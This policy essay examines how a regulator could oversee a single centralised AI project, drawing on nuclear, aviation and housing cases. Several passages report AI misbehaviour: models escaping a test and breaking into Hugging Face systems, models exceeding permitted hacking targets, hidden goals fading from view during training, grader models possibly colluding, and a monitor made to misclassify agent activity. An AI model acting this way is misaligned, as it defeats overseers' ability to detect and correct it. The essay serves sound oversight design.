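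They also suggest a compromise, in which the central project would do only the initial training and safety testing. It would have to share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This could help a regulator a lot, because the country would still have engineers outside the project who knew the technology well. But those companies would depend on the project for their models and might hesitate to criticise it.

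### What the regulator could still find out

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. VentureBeat reported that both found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted attempts to get round their safeguards, while general chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. A regulator could not have relied on the exchange, because it was voluntary and covered only public models. But each company had people who could test the other's models properly and no reason to play down the problems they found. With only one developer, there would be no rival to do this testing. Brundage wants companies to test one another's models in this way while they cooperate on safety, but once they had merged their work they would be testing their own.

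Rivals also make it harder to keep a secret. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography separately, so neither could have been confident that its own silence would keep the government from finding out. One company's bad news may also lead another to check its own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed break-ins by its own models (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Freddie Mac's accounting scandal similarly led Fannie Mae's regulator to examine Fannie Mae's accounting.

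A government that owned the project could demand any document it liked. But the regulator might not benefit, because the department in charge of the project would have its own reasons to keep problems quiet, much as Japan's industry ministry did when it housed the nuclear safety agency.

### Experts, comparisons and the power to stop

Most of the people who could judge the project's technical claims might be working for it. Hastings-Woodhouse expects a government project to absorb many or even most of the companies' employees. She would look for board members at CAISI and at small research organisations such as METR, which evaluates AI models. Universities are not an easy substitute, since most of the 111 AI experts in a survey she cites had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. The regulator might try to hire people who leave the project, but MAGIC's scientists would have to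 sign clauses barring them from similar work afterwards. Those clauses would need an exception for work at the regulator.

Comparisons between developers already help public evaluators. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that Britain's AISI had run a hacking test in which models from OpenAI and another developer sometimes went beyond the permitted targets. AISI identified 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model. The counts don't show which developer's models behave better, because AISI may have run one developer's models far more often, but AISI set the test, so it could work out the rates. With only one developer, AISI would have little basis for judging whether two events were a lot, or whether a careful developer could have avoided them.

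The regulator could still compare the project's new models with its older ones. This would show whether behaviour was improving, but an older model can't be a benchmark for something it was unable to do. A foreign project might be a more useful comparison if its government shared the results, but a secret military project would reveal very little, and if the single developer were a worldwide consortium, there would be no foreign project to study.

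A government that owns the project has the legal power to stop it but may not want to use it. The American housing regulator has faced this conflict since it took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In Forethought's Intelsat plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone and to block any vote to halt the project. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Starting a training run is not listed as a major decision, although members would set the general rules for scaling up models, which would require a two-thirds vote.

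The leaders of every founding member would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. This is a stronger check than the voting rules, but it is a drastic one, like the power to take a television station off the air. An ally that relied on the United States for its defence would probably use it only in an extreme emergency, and only if it knew about the emergency.

In one respect, stopping AI development is easier than stopping an electricity company, because the government can block the next training run and leave the models people already use switched on. ITER similarly carried on with other work at its hold point. The government could lose this advantage if the AI project became powerful enough. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether rapid progress could turn the first project to build AGI into a de facto world government. This is only one of several outcomes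 the paper discusses, but it is a reason to settle the regulator's powers before the regulator needs to use them.

### Which remedies would still work

A public laboratory with its own computing power would address the regulator's lack of data and independent experts. France's nuclear regulator shows that a state can maintain such a laboratory, though research is the first thing such a regulator cuts. The laboratory should cost much less than the European institution's €30 billion because it would not need to train the world's best model, but it would need the project's actual models. Brundage notes that researchers who study how models work internally must either join a company or use open models that are somewhat behind the best ones. A law could require the project to hand over copies, but each copy would be another target for thieves.

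The best direct evidence concerns resident evaluators. In March 2026 one person from METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic, attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. By changing a single setting, METR could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators should have continuous, employee-like access and publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

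That summer METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Both visits took place because the companies agreed to them, but a regulator would need a legal right of entry. The regulator could not move resident evaluators to another company if they grew too close to the staff, just as it could not move nuclear inspectors in a country with one operator. Developers also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, but a sole developer would have no domestic competitors.

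Hold points would suit a single project well. Hastings-Woodhouse would put them before and after the main training run, before staff use the model, and before it gets access to new systems or more computing power. At each one, the project would have to give the board evidence that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. The history of ITER supports stopping before a step that is hard to reverse. But ITER's regulator could ask for calculations about concrete and welds, which engineers know how to do. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet produce a watertight safety argument for a very advanced model, and concludes that long pauses are likely. A board that keeps refusing will face heavy pressure to accept weaker evidence.

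Access to raw data would protect the regulator from the kind of selection that Chubu practised with its earthquake simulations. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which signs that a model was secretly pursuing its own aims increased during training and then stopped being visible. An evaluator who saw only the finished model could miss them. The project should therefore have to keep intermediate versions of each model and full training records, and let the regulator choose what to examine.

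The volume of data is a serious obstacle. At five minutes each, a million records of agents at work would take one person about 46 years to read. A random sample would be manageable, but like a short test before release, it could easily miss rare events, which may be the most important ones.

Whistleblowers matter more when there are no competitors to complain. Japan's regulator learned of Chubu's fraud from an outside tip. But someone who reports the only employer in their field may lose their career. American law protects employees of government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous a model is. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests considering a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She also recommends a procedure like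 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement. MAGIC's secrecy rules would discourage reporting, since its scientists could go to prison for breaking them. Any such rules should exempt reports to the regulator.

Funding outside annual votes would have helped OFHEO, because Fannie Mae's allies in Congress could attack it through its budget. A fixed sum would not be enough for an AI regulator. If the project's spending doubled every year and the regulator's budget stayed the same, then after three years the budget would be an eighth as large relative to that spending. Congress could tie the budget to the project's spending on computing power, but this would give the regulator a small interest in the project's growth. Secure funding would not protect the regulator from a President who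 could replace its leaders.

A second regulator abroad could act when the domestic one hesitates, as several did with the 737 MAX, but it could not stop the project from training models. Under Belfield's scheme, countries without approved regulation could not import advanced chips. That would put more pressure on chip buyers than on the United States, which would lead the project. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have more influence, because the project would rely on countries like them for chip-making equipment and parts. A foreign regulator best suits a multinational project, since members could demand inspection rights in return for their money. A secret national project would probably refuse foreign inspectors.

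Separate teams inside the project might replace some of what the regulator lost when competition ended. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, as an alternative to a single site. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who estimate risks from those who manage them, and have a different team audit the project's safety work.

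A second team is more useful the more its thinking differs from the first team's. Suppose each team misses 30% of dangerous faults. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 9% of dangerous faults would get past both. If half of each team's misses came from a shared assumption, about 18% would. Comparisons between Railtrack's regions had the same weakness. Internal teams are cheap enough to be worth having, but the same leaders can overrule both teams or merge them when money is short.

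### Speed, standards and borrowed tools

AI changes much faster than aircraft or reactors. If an AI project replaced its best model every three months, a review that took almost a year, as France's review of ITER did, would finish about four models too late. An airliner also keeps roughly the same design after certification, whereas developers constantly retrain their models and give them new tools and permissions. A regulator that approves a model may therefore know little about the system the developer's staff are using a month later. This favours evaluators who stay on site over a large examination before release.

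A nuclear regulator can also hold designers to settled limits. In the United States, for example, designers must show that they expect a reactor to have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The Centre for Future Generations says that no standard framework exists for managing the risks of advanced AI, so its European institution would start from the companies' own policies.

Those policies differ in ways that help a regulator. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's policy called for new tests at every doubling of effective computing power, which also counts improvements in method. Anthropic's called for them at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, that means six, three or two rounds of tests. If the developer with two rounds says more would be impractical, a regulator can point to the one with six. With a single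 developer, the regulator would have only that developer's opinion of what was practical.

Unlike a reactor, AI could also help its regulator, because it can read records far faster than people can. A regulator facing millions of records will have little choice but to use it. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. If the best tools come from the firm, the regulator will be checking the firm's work with the firm's own product. Charnock and colleagues warn that models used to grade other models can be fooled, and might cooperate with a model in training to hide its faults.

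The regulator could use an older model, a foreign one or one its own laboratory had trained, though each might miss things the best model would notice. It could also test its tools by planting known faults in the records. If a tool found 40 of 50 planted faults, it would probably catch about 80% of similar ones, but the test would show much less about kinds of fault nobody had thought to plant. A capable model might also recognise that it was being tested. During one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%.
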